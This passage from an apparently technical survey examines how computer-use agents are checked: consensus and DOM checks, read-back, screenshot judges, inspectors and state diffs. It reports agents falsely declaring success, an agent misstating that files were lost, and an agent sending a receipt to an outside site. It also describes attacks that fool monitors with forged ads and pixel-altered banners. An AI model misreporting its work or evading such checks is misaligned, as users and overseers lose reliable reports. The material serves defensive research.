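3. In the multi-modal consensus check, a second vision model, typically from a different company, receives the screenshot, the instruction and the first model's answer. It should object if the answer doesn't fit the picture.
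4. If a check raises an objection, the agent stops and returns a record of the run to the user.

| Check | Fake cookie notices caught | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DOM consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-modal consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two checks faced different attacks, so the table can't show which is better. The samples are also tiny. Six catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Foerster and colleagues add that some attacks failed because the plan searched only for buttons and the fake notice contained none, so the check itself may not have stopped all six.

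All but one of the false alarms came from a checker flagging a real cookie notice as fake. In the other, the DOM check flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay. The agent had up to five attempts at each task, so a single attempt would cause fewer false alarms than the table shows. Running the 17 tasks cost $5.40 without the checks, $11.57 with the DOM check and $18.37 with both.

Zhang and colleagues compared three simpler defences for agents that choose elements from a list. The first was an instruction to the model to trust the screenshot. The second cropped the screenshot to the chosen element, checked whether it showed the intended target, and blocked the click if it didn't. The third used the same check but, instead of blocking the click, searched the other elements for one whose picture matched. The table gives the range of results across four models when the page structure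 contained the wrong text.

| Defence | Clicked the element with the misleading text | Failed to click the right element |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Check and refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Check and search again | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The instruction hardly helped, although a similar one had worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer a question. These agents had to make their choice through the list, which contained the wrong text. Checking and refusing stopped most of the wrong clicks but didn't complete the task. Searching again completed some tasks but required about two extra model calls per action. It also relied on the positions in the page structure, so it didn't protect against errors in them.

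### When one party writes both channels

Cross-checking relies on the two channels rarely being wrong together. Let $E_1$ be the event that the screenshot misleads the agent and $E_2$ the event that the structure does. Then

$$\Pr(E_1 \cap E_2) = \Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2 \mid E_1).$$

If each channel misled the agent on 5% of pages and the errors were independent, both would mislead it on only 0.25%. That may be roughly right for accidental errors, since a developer who forgets to update a label hasn't changed the picture. But someone who controls both channels can make them agree, which pushes $\Pr(E_2 \mid E_1)$, the probability that the second channel misleads the agent when the first does, towards 1 and the combined rate back towards 5%.

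In Foerster and colleagues' standard image advertisements, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link, and the advertising network's code adds the frame labelled "Advertisement". The DOM check works there because the attacker does not write the label. In their HTML advertisements, the advertiser also writes the code inside the frame. The attackers' code replaced the "Advertisement" label in the simplified structure with one for a cookie notice, so the structure matched the deceptive picture and the DOM check failed.

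Using a second model doesn't guarantee an independent check either. In another attack, Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website until the vision model chose a link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database, and gave the plausible reason that the drug was a natural product. The second model received this answer along with the screenshot and raised no objection. It might have done better if it had located the target itself before seeing the first model's answer. The researchers demonstrated the attack once, on one small open model, and used that model's internal calculations to design the banner.

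Even well-meant repairs can make the page structure less independent of the picture. *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (2026) presents a program that finds images without descriptions, uses GPT-4o to write them, and adds them to the page's code. This helps people who use screen readers and gives DOM-based agents information they would otherwise lack. But if the model misreads an image, its mistake enters the page structure, where another program could take it for independent evidence of what the image shows.

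Adding a third source helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) presents a program that compares the DOM, the accessibility tree and text recognised in the screenshot before it allows an action. Without an extra check of how characters look, every attack with look-alike characters succeeded. When the program did not check the accessibility tree against the DOM, 25% of attacks with invented tree entries succeeded.

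A useful check therefore has to include something that the suspected party can't write. If the suspect is an advertiser, the browser can report which frame a button belongs to and which company's server supplied it. If the suspect is another customer who has posted a misleading review, the shop's order record is good evidence. But if the shop is dishonest, its page, its API and any approval prompt built from them could all show the same false total. The user would then need an outside record, such as the amount the bank is about to charge.

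## Acting on summaries, memories and tool replies

When an agent presses "Place order", it may no longer have the page where it read the total, only a line in its notes such as "total is 53 dollars, under the limit". Many agents act largely on accounts like this, which are text that a program or a model has written about the state. An account can be a condensed page, a compacted history of earlier steps, a helper agent's report, or a tool's reply.

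Let $S$ be the underlying state, $o_1, \dots, o_t$ the agent's observations, and $m$ an account made from those observations alone. Then

$$I(S; m) \le I(S; o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

By the data-processing inequality, rewriting observations can lose information about the state but can't add any. The rewritten version can still contain claims that no observation supports. For example, an agent might click the button to place an order and write "order placed" without checking that the order went through. When it later reads its notes, it will have no way to tell that guess from what it read on the page.

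### Condensed pages

Kwon and Lee's system shortens a web page by dividing its accessibility tree into regions, such as a set of search filters or a list of products. For each region, a small language model writes one line on its purpose and a summary of its current state. When the agent opens a page, its main model reads these descriptions and picks the regions that seem relevant to the task. The agent then receives those regions in detail, but only the purpose line for each of the others.

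Suppose the lamp shop's warning about express delivery is in a region that the model didn't pick. The agent might receive only "Shows store announcements". It can tell that the region exists and can open every region in full with an action called `view_all`, but the description gives it no reason to do so. It also can't tell whether the description is right, because it sees a small model's judgement of the region's purpose instead of the page's own text.

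Kwon and Lee tested the system on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. With GPT-5.1, the system shortened observations by 30% and raised the success rate from 45.2% to 47.5%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it shortened them by 52% and raised the success rate from 39.4% to 41.6%. Leaving things out can evidently improve a model's performance. But GPT-5.1 did worse on two of the five kinds of site, including the discussion forum, where its success rate fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. The averages also don't show how often a hidden region caused a failure.

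The small models may also do worse on messy pages. Kwon and Lee used GPT-5 mini to label 21,974 pages for training, then kept only the 2,052 on which it found no badly formed regions. They attribute most of the exclusions to noise on real websites, which a deployed agent can't exclude.

### Compacted histories

A run of several hundred steps can produce more text and images than a model can take in at once. When Yang and colleagues' agent nears that limit, it replaces the oldest part of its history with a summary and removes the images. It also keeps a checklist outside the history, and the program shows this checklist to the model at every turn.

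After compaction, the agent can tell that a summary has replaced the original, but it can't compare the two. The summary may keep facts without recording how the agent learned them. Similarly, a tick on a checklist records the agent's belief that a step is done, but not the basis for that belief.

When Yang and colleagues removed compaction and the checklist from the agent, its partial-credit score fell by less than the 10.3 points it lost when its main model had to operate the screen itself. Because they removed both features together, the test doesn't show how much compaction contributes.

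*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can either click on the screen or call software tools. The paper's agent keeps its last four screenshots and a one-line summary of every earlier step. The model writes each summary in the same reply as the action, before the executor carries the action out. Suppose the summary is "Set the quantity to 2", but the keystroke goes into the search box. A few steps later, the screenshot that showed the mistake has dropped out of the history but the summary is still there, so it looks as if the agent did set the quantity.

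### Reports from helper agents

The main agent in Yang and colleagues' system works through code and hands screen and browser work to helpers. Each helper starts with an empty history and a narrow task, and returns a short report. Helpers make about 98 of the roughly 155 model turns in an average run. The main agent therefore receives only reports on nearly two thirds of the run, and these leave out the screenshots and most of the failed attempts.

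A guess can harden into a fact as it passes from one model to the next. For example:

1. A helper clicks "Save" in a calendar and sees the dialog close.
2. It reports, "Saved the event."
3. The main agent's compacted history reads, "The event is in the calendar."

The helper observed only that the dialog had closed. The main agent can't tell from the report whether the helper reopened the calendar. It could check the event data itself if the calendar stored its data in a file that code can read. But one reason it calls the screen helper is that it has found no such file, so the reports it relies on most may also be the hardest for it to check.

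Foerster and colleagues' planning model depends even more on reports. It never receives an image of the screen, so if the vision model gives a wrong answer, the planner has no image to check it against.

### What a tool's reply establishes

A reply of "success" to the lamp order could mean at least three things:

| What has happened | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The server received the request | `202 Accepted` | The server may reject the order later or never process it. |
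| The command ran | `success: true`, or an exit code of 0 | It may have changed nothing, or the wrong thing. |
| The state now holds the value | A new read of order 1042 returns a quantity of 2 | The order may have changed since, or the read may come from an old copy. |

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp on the control panel went dark when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark lamp to mean it was shut, and cooling water kept escaping.

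Fan and colleagues found the same confusion in software tools. Between 98% and 100% of their agent's tool calls ran without an error, but none of its 23 calls to a pattern-based find-and-replace tool or its 16 calls to convert a file's format had the intended effect. The server returned `success: true` even when the search pattern matched nothing. Including `replacements: 0` in the reply would have exposed the problem.

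They also tried rewarding the model during training for each new tool call that ran without an error, except calls that only read something. The agent went from using a tool in 3% of spreadsheet tasks to 33%, but it completed no more of the tasks held back for testing than before.

Simply offering tools had mixed effects. On the 309 tasks, tools raised a reasoning model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered a related model's rate, without explicit reasoning, from 25.4% to 19.5%. With tools available, the reasoning model wrongly declared success on 21.7% of tasks and the other model on 33.0%. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the different results.

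An empty reply is just as easy to misread. In *Glob file search returns zero results when target_directory is on another drive*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's support forum, Cursor support confirms a known fault on Windows where the file search could return nothing if the folder was on a different drive from the project, even though the files were there. In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user on Google's AI developer forum reports that the agent took "0 results" to mean that a function didn't exist and began to damage working code.

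Delayed writes can make even a careful check misleading. Suppose the shop accepts the lamp order and queues it. If the agent checks the order list two seconds later and finds nothing, it may order again, and the user will receive four lamps. The shop can prevent this by returning a job number that the agent can use to check whether the order is "pending", "done" or "failed", so the agent can tell a slow order from a lost one.

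A reply can also get lost. If the connection breaks after the shop has saved the order, the agent receives the same timeout error it would get if the request had never arrived. It should record "order sent, outcome unknown". If it writes "order failed", it may later take that as a reason to try again.

### Dropping the screenshot after a successful call

A screenshot costs Fan and colleagues' agent about 2,000 tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes. If a tool has just reported success in words, the next picture may seem redundant. They therefore tested a rule for what the agent receives after call $c_{i-1}$:

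$$\tilde{o}_i = \begin{cases} \text{a short text placeholder} & \text{if } c_{i-1} \text{ was a tool call that ran without error,} \\ \text{the screenshot } o_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They combined this rule with a shorter image history, keeping two screenshots instead of the agent's usual four. The table shows averages over five runs of the 309 tasks, using the reasoning model before any further training.

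| Screenshots kept | Drop the one after a successful tool call? | Tasks completed | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four | no | 34.5% | 337,100 |
| Last four | yes | 32.3% | 342,400 |
| Last two | no | 30.6% | 226,100 |
| Last two | yes | 30.6% | 219,500 |

The shorter history produced nearly all of the saving and the only loss of accuracy that clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The drop rule rarely removed anything because tool calls made up only 2.8% of the agent's steps.

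Fan and colleagues suspected that the agent did worse because it had never learned to work with so few screenshots. They trained it on 74 of the tasks with both restrictions in place, then tested it under the same restrictions. The trained agent completed 37.8% of all the tasks, compared with 33.0% for the untrained agent with its full set of screenshots, and it used 53% as much input as the untrained agent. Most of that lead came from the 74 training tasks. On the other 235, the two agents did about equally well.

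So the agent could work with about half the input without a measurable loss, once it had been trained under the same rule. But this result compares it with an agent that had no extra training. A version trained with full screenshots had already reached 41.0% after 30 training steps, although it used about 1.6 times as many tokens in total. Fan and colleagues also report that the recovery did not carry over to held-out tasks, so the agent may have improved at particular tasks without learning a general way to manage with fewer screenshots.

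The drop rule also relies on a tool's confirmation that a call ran, which doesn't show that the call changed anything. When a find-and-replace call runs but matches nothing, the rule discards the screenshot in which the agent could have seen the unchanged text. It would be safer to drop the screenshot only when the reply includes evidence of a change, such as a nonzero number of replacements.

### The Gemini CLI files

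In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through a computer's command line. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent moved Gupta's files into a folder that it had failed to create, which destroyed all but one of them. The files had in fact survived. The session and Gupta's own posts, as quoted and discussed on frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, suggest this sequence:

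1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to `anuraag_xyz project`.
2. The agent couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create a new folder next to the old one. The two dots stand for the parent folder, in this case the Windows desktop.
3. It assumed that the command had worked and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
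4. It listed the old folder. The files were gone but the subfolders remained, so it moved those one by one.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent couldn't find it either. It concluded that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and told Gupta, "I have lost your data."
6. Gupta later found the files in the root folder of the C: drive, and apologised on GitHub for the alarm.

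Nobody has confirmed that the folder was never created. Gupta originally concluded, in an analysis written with the help of AI, that Windows had given every file the same new name, so each one overwrote the last. Commenters objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name that doesn't exist, and the fact that the files were recovered also counts against overwriting. One commenter suggested that `mkdir` had worked, but that the two dots led somewhere other than the desktop. The files' location fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Cursor had a similar fault in *Cursor unable to read files*, another thread on its forum, where an agent wrote a user's code into Cursor's own installation folder. Support suspected that the agent was working from the wrong base folder.

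The agent would have exposed the error if, between `mkdir` and `move`, it had listed the new folder by its full path, from `C:\` through `Desktop\anuraag_xyz project`. Whether `mkdir` had failed or had created the folder elsewhere, the listing would have shown that no such folder existed on the desktop. Listing the relative path `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` might not have helped, because `..` could have pointed to the same wrong place. The agent did list the old folder, but that showed only that the files had left.

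Incident databases then repeated the agent's guess as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records Gupta's report that the tool had permanently deleted the files, but omits the later correction. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, lists "irreversible data loss". Gupta wrote that the agent's replies, and later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had misdirected the search.

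### Keeping claims tied to their sources

An agent's notes can keep readings and guesses apart if each entry records where it came from and when. For the lamps, two entries might look like this:

```text
total = 53 dollars
  basis: read from the shop's checkout reply
  time:  14:02:10

order placed = yes
  basis: inferred from a click on e12; no order record read
  time:  14:02:31
```

A value's timestamp should show when the agent read it. If the agent reads a total at 14:02 and compacts its history at 14:30, the total must keep the 14:02 timestamp, or it will look newer than it is. The program around the model should fill in these timestamps, because models can miscopy such details, as Phi-4-mini did with version numbers in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

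A link to the source can show that a correct figure describes the wrong thing. In one of Yang and colleagues' calendar tasks, a file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar had saved only 8, so a note that read "14 events" would have been true of the file but not of the calendar. In another task, the agent had to find the current status of 40 sales leads. A separate checking program traced each status to its source and rejected one because it came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email with the right status. For web pages, it helps to save the original screenshot as well as the address, because the page may change later.

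An agent can work from short summaries for most of a run and still avoid making a payment based on an old note, if it rereads the few values that matter just before a commit.

The new reading has to come from the shop itself, because asking the model to reconsider its notes only produces another description of the shop. If a search returns nothing, the agent should try searching another way before acting on that result. When Cursor's file search was faulty, its support team advised users to have the agent search through the terminal.

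## Checking whether an action took effect

Suppose that when the agent presses "Place order", a script on the lamp shop's page immediately replaces the form with a thank-you message and sends the order in the background, without waiting for the server to respond. Developers often build pages this way to make them feel faster. But the agent's login has expired, so the server rejects the order, and the script ignores the rejection.

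| Where to look | What is there |
|---|---|
| The screen | "Thank you! Your lamps are on their way." |
| The DOM | the same message |
| The agent's final report | "I ordered two lamps for 53 dollars." |
| The shop's order records | nothing |

Placing the order is the commit here. The commit failed but the agent reported success, so the run is a silent error. The run would also be a silent error if the order had been saved but was wrong, duplicated or not permitted.

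Read-back would have caught the error. It means fetching the saved state after a commit to check that it holds what the user wanted. The agent, or a program running alongside it, would ask the server for today's orders and get an empty list. The read-back should also compare any orders it finds with the user's request, because the list would not be empty if the agent had ordered only one lamp or had placed the order for two lamps twice.

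A read-back can be more or less thorough. Abrich's checking program, the one from the duplicate-record experiment, has four levels:

1. **Same screen.** The program looks at the page after the save for error messages, unsaved fields and a confirmation number.
2. **Reopened record.** It goes back to the list and opens the record afresh.
3. **Separate session.** It reads the record in another browser session with read-only access.
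4. **System of record.** It queries the database, the API or the saved file directly.

The thank-you message might pass a careless check at the first level, but the order would be missing at the other three. The program can't always go past the first level, because some forms resubmit when reloaded. It therefore records the weakest level used during a run in a signed receipt, so a reader can tell whether the check queried the database or relied only on what the screen showed.

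### Counting silent errors

Abrich measures checkers with two rates. Over $M$ runs, let $A_i = 1$ if the system reports run $i$ as finished, and let $C_i = 1$ if the saved result is right and the agent broke no rules on the way. Then

$$\text{silent error rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i(1 - C_i), \qquad \text{verified completion rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i C_i.$$

A system can also stop and ask a person. $A_i = 0$ for that run, and it counts towards neither rate. A checker that stopped every run would have no silent errors but also no completions, so the silent error rate means little without the completion rate.

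### Screenshot judges and state-checking programs

The cheapest checker to set up is a model that looks at screenshots of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded. A program that tests the saved state takes more work, because someone has to write it for the task. For the lamps it might be:

```text
orders = orders placed by this user since the run began
pass if there is exactly one order
    and it contains 2 lamps and nothing else
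    and its total is below 60
```

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents such programs for 33 desktop applications. Each program reads the application's state from the most reliable source available, such as a saved file, a settings database or a browser's debugging interface. To compare the programs with a screenshot judge, the researchers had people label 120 finished runs. The judge was a model that read the agent's actions and reasoning, then examined the screenshots it selected as most relevant.

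| Checker | Agreed with people on the whole task | Agreed on individual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| State-checking program | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |
| Screenshot judge | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring cells but typed both into one. In a screenshot, this looks almost the same as the correct result, but a program that reads the workbook finds an empty cell. In another run, the decisive evidence was an error line in a terminal, and a screenshot shows only the terminal text in view.

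Checking programs can also be wrong, often by rejecting correct work. An agent correctly tagged three photographs in the photo application darktable, but the checking program looked for the tag's name in `library.db`, and the current version of darktable stores it in `data.db`. The query failed, the program treated the failure as a missing tag, and the run lost four of its ten points. To find such faults, Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' results with those of a model that reviewed the recordings. The results differed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic repair process fixed all but eight.

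Before these repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 85% of the labelled runs, not far above the judge's 79%. They reached 94% only after a model helped debug them. The benchmark leaves out 17 tasks whose success a program couldn't fully test, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right boxes. The test software tries to save the agent's work before checking it, so an agent that didn't save could still pass.

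### How screenshot judges go wrong

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model it uses and what that model is given. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 phone runs and tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from a simple method that gives the model the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run. Giving the model only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

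The researchers also looked at the hardest runs, which at least four of five established methods had misjudged. The direction of the errors changed with the model:

| Model | Good runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Frequent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 | relied on the last screen and missed success earlier in the run; didn't recognise an unfamiliar sign of success |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 | overlooked a condition such as "nearest"; accepted a partly finished task |

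Voting can shift the balance between these errors. With GPT-5-mini, a rule that accepted any run approved by at least three of the six methods accepted 93.3% of the successful runs, and 90.0% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. When the rule required five approvals, 95.1% of the accepted runs had succeeded, but only 67.4% of the successful runs were accepted. A user who mainly wants to avoid silent errors might choose the stricter rule if someone has time to look at the rejected runs.

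All these figures measure agreement with people who also judged the runs from recordings. If an app displayed a success message but saved nothing, the people and the judge could both have called the run a success, and the judge's answer would have counted as correct. The study may therefore overstate how well judges detect errors that don't appear on screen. It may also understate how well state-checking programs do. On tasks from AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark that has its own such programs, the programs rejected about one in eight of the runs that people had called successful. Some of those may have been real failures that only the programs could detect.

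### Models that inspect the machine

A model with tools can look for evidence itself, which avoids writing a separate program for every task. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe an inspector that starts work after the agent has stopped:

1. It looks around the machine to learn which applications, folders and databases exist.
2. It turns the user's request into a list of requirements.
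3. It tests each requirement by reading files, querying databases or taking screenshots. It can only use commands from a fixed list meant for reading.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings. One reading of the saved state is enough to confirm a requirement, but two separate findings must agree to refute it. The agent's own statement that it finished can't confirm anything.
5. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the inspector abstains.

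The researchers compared it with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the machine. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The reference verdicts came from each benchmark's official checker.

| Software | Checker | Verdicts that matched | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 69.7% |
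| | Generated script | 82.4% | 16.9% | 84.8% |
| | Inspector | 90.5% | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| Desktop | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| | Generated script | 75.9% | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| | Inspector | 79.5% | 13.9% | 71.3% |
| Scientific software | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| | Generated script | 76.9% | 21.7% | 72.5% |
| | Inspector | 86.4% | 5.4% | 60.0% |

In one phone task, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The judge and the script both accepted the run, but the inspector read the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

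The inspector's clearest advantage is that it accepts fewer failed runs. Its rate of agreement with the reference is harder to interpret, because the table counts every abstention as a rejection. Agents failed 76.3% of the tasks in scientific software, so a checker that rejected everything would have agreed with the reference more often than the screenshot judge did. The phone judges in Wang and colleagues' study did better with more than one screenshot, so this judge might have too. The reference also contains errors, and Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the inspector's 28 wrongly accepted desktop runs to mistakes by the official checker.

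Reading stored data mainly helped the inspector reach a decision more often. It decided 45% of the phone tasks when it could only look at the interface and 82% when it had access to files and databases. It wrongly accepted three runs in each case. A check took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script.

*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order among methods for judging whether an agent had completed a desktop task. A judge that saw only the last screenshot had an F1 score of 0.44, and one that saw every screenshot scored 0.57. Two existing inspectors scored about 0.69, and the paper's own inspector scored 0.75. The inspectors needed a live machine, so each examined fresh runs, and part of the difference in scores could come from the runs.

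### When the checker doesn't know the right answer

A state-checking program usually contains the right answer, because whoever wrote the task also wrote down the expected result. In everyday use, there is often no expected result to compare against. An inspector can still confirm that a file exists, but it has to recalculate the figures in the file to judge whether they are correct.

Yang and colleagues tested a separate model, called the finish gate, that checks their agent's work when the agent declares a task finished. The gate receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or the expected values, and it can't use the file editor. It has to find the file or record that the user asked for and check what is there. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work, up to three times. In the calendar task, the gate found that only 8 of 14 events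 had been saved.

The gate's final verdicts on 105 results were:

| | Result fully correct | Result imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected it | 1 | 8 |

The gate wrongly passed 68 of 76 imperfect results, although some of these were nearly right. Yang and colleagues found that a structural check, which tests whether the right file exists in the right place and format, could have caught only 14 of the 68. In most of the others, the agent had saved its work properly, but the work contained wrong values or other reasoning errors. The gate reads the same sources as the agent and tends to interpret them in the same way. If the user asks for last month's sales and the agent fails to subtract refunds, the gate may well make the same mistake and get the same wrong total.

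Passing this gate is therefore very weak evidence that a result is right. Of the 96 results that passed, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the results that reached the gate. The gate was more useful for prompting repairs. It sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of these ended fully correct. Without the gate, the agent's success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks.

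The lamp order is easier to check because the user's request contains the expected values. A checker needs no judgement to see whether the order is for two lamps and costs less than 60 dollars.

### Checking every step or only the commits

It may seem safest to check after every action, but false alarms add up. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to a sound step with probability $\varepsilon$, and a run has $T$ steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run is

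$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate and 25 steps,

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.723,$$

so the checker stops 72.3% of sound runs at least once. If the same run has two commits and the checker examines only those, the figure is $1 - 0.95^2$, or just under 10%. Abrich estimates that typical office workflows have 15 to 60 steps and one to three commits.

A checker's errors are seldom independent. An unusual colour scheme, for example, may cause it to wrongly flag many steps in one run and none in another, so false alarms would affect fewer runs than the formula gives. But the checker's error rate on unfamiliar software can also be far above 5%. In Abrich's test on 120 recorded desktop runs, a vision model that checked every step stopped all 63 sound runs.

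Checking only commits catches every error in the saved state if the checker recognises every action that changes that state as a commit. Some of these actions are easy to miss. Opening an unread message looks like reading but changes the mailbox, and an editor that saves automatically makes a lasting change at almost every keystroke. A read-back also detects an error only after the commit. Someone can still correct a misspelled name in a form, but after a mistaken payment the money has already gone.

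Checking only at commits doesn't make a screenshot more informative either. On the same 120 runs, a small vision model that looked only at commits wrongly stopped 24 of the 63 sound runs. After Abrich adjusted it to each application's appearance, it stopped 11 of them, but it caught only 15 of the 57 failures.

From a single frame, the model's AUROC was 0.523. AUROC is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing. This model could learn little from one desktop screenshot, but larger models can do more. In Wang and colleagues' phone tests, judges that received only the last screenshot and the agent's actions agreed with people on 80% to 86% of runs. Abrich's version that compares the first and last frames reached an AUROC of 0.79 on four applications outside its training data.

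### A wrapper that checks commits

Abrich's own answer is a wrapper, a program that runs around an existing agent. His company, OpenAdapt.AI, sells services based on it. The wrapper leaves ordinary navigation alone and does the following at each commit:

1. Before the action, fixed rules test whether the names and amounts come from the task's documents and whether the action would break a stated policy.
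2. The wrapper writes "pending" to a log on disk, which survives a crash, and lets the action go ahead.
3. It reads the result back. If the result matches, it changes the log entry to "committed".
4. If something differs, it gives the agent the expected and actual values and allows up to two repairs.
5. If the result still doesn't match, or information is missing, it stops and hands the case to a person.

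Two of the trials had very different outcomes. One used web tasks with company policies, such as asking for consent before a change, and the other used hospital administration tasks.

| Outcome | Web tasks, agent alone | Web tasks, with wrapper | Hospital tasks, agent alone | Hospital tasks, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported finished, correct | 2 | 3 | 20 | 6 |
| Reported finished, wrong (silent error) | 42 | 12 | 32 | 1 |
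| Stopped for a person, would have been wrong | – | 29 | – | 28 |
| Stopped for a person, would have been correct | – | 0 | – | 17 |
| Total runs | 44 | 44 | 52 | 52 |

With the wrapper, silent errors on the web tasks fell from 95.5% to 27.3%. Checks at the commits alone reduced them to 50.0%, and adding policy checks and pauses for missing information accounted for the rest. The agent hardly ever completed these tasks within the rules, with or without the wrapper, but the wrapper made most of its failures visible, and all 29 stops were justified.

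On the hospital tasks, silent errors fell from 61.5% to 1.9%, but verified completions also fell, from 38.5% to 11.5%. The wrapper stopped 45 of 52 runs, and 17 of those would have been correct. Stopping this often may be acceptable where a wrong record could harm a patient and staff can confirm a case in seconds. But it leaves little of the work automated, and a person who approves dozens of harmless stops may start approving the others without looking.

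In a trial with business software, the wrapper removed all five silent errors and raised verified completions from 11 to 13, but 16 runs are too few to rule out chance. On 12 clinical tasks, silent errors fell from 11 to none because the wrapper did not certify any run. It can check that a doctor's note exists, but not whether the medical judgement in it is sound.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can place the right order and also subscribe the user to a newsletter. A read-back of the order alone would miss this. To catch it, a checker has to compare the state before and after the run. Let $D$ be the set of changes it finds, $R$ the changes that the task requires, and $P$ the changes that it permits. The run leaves an acceptable state if

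$$R \subseteq D \subseteq P.$$

In the lamp example, $R$ contains one new order for two lamps. $P$ also includes an emptied cart and a smaller stock of lamps, but not a newsletter subscription.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison on 28 workflows in Windows software, including programs for dental practices and clinics. Each run started on a fresh virtual machine. The test software recorded the relevant files, database rows and windows before the agent began and after it stopped. For the results in the table, each agent followed instructions written by experts and tried each workflow once.

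| Model | Finished, state correct | Failed, no harm done | Reported finished, result wrong | Failed, unwanted changes left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

One agent had to add a patient to the dental software. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. An agent that gave up without saving anything would have caused less trouble, because someone could have run the task again.

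Reintjes and colleagues call the third and fourth outcomes unsafe side effects, but the third also includes runs in which the agent only looked something up and returned the wrong answer. Some of the ten such outcomes for Kimi K2.5 may therefore not have damaged any records. GPT-5.4 had no unsafe side effects, but it finished only one workflow, so this is weak evidence that it acts safely. It completed 68.3% of the tasks in *OpenComputer*, so its failures on these workflows may have been due more to the test setup than to its ability.

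The researchers repeated the test with instructions that a model had written from screen recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 workflows instead of 22, but the number of runs with a wrong result or unwanted changes stayed at three. That number didn't change for five of the six models tested, so a completion rate is a poor guide to how much damage an agent does.

On a live system, the comparison would also include other people's changes. A program would have to limit the comparison to the user's own records or use a log that records who made each change.

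Some harm leaves no trace in the files that a checker compares. One agent in *SCOUT* had to convert a receipt to PDF and did so by uploading it to an outside website. The upload is visible in the screenshots and the list of actions, but not in the finished PDF. In another case, the screenshots didn't show which files a permissions change had affected, but an inspector found that it let every user of the machine read hidden password databases.

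Tools alone didn't make models good at finding harm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the two existing inspectors had F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.29 for detecting unsafe runs, well below the 0.69 of a judge that received every screenshot. The inspectors could examine the machine but didn't first determine what to look for. The researchers' own inspector has a model without tools list what could go wrong in the task, then investigates. It scored 0.75, but only 0.53 when a single prompt covered both steps.

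### Read-back for each kind of agent

Read-back is usually easiest for an agent that uses an API. After sending the `complete` request for the lamps, the agent can fetch the checkout session again and use a line or two of code to compare the quantity and total with the user's request. The success message from `complete` does not count as a read-back, for the same reasons that apply to any tool's reply.

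A DOM-based agent can open the order history, and a program can compare the text there with the expected values. This works better if the page comes fresh from the server than if the browser shows a copy it stored earlier.

A pixel-based agent has to find the record by clicking and then read it from a screenshot. If it misread a digit when it filled in the form, it may misread the same digit again when it checks.

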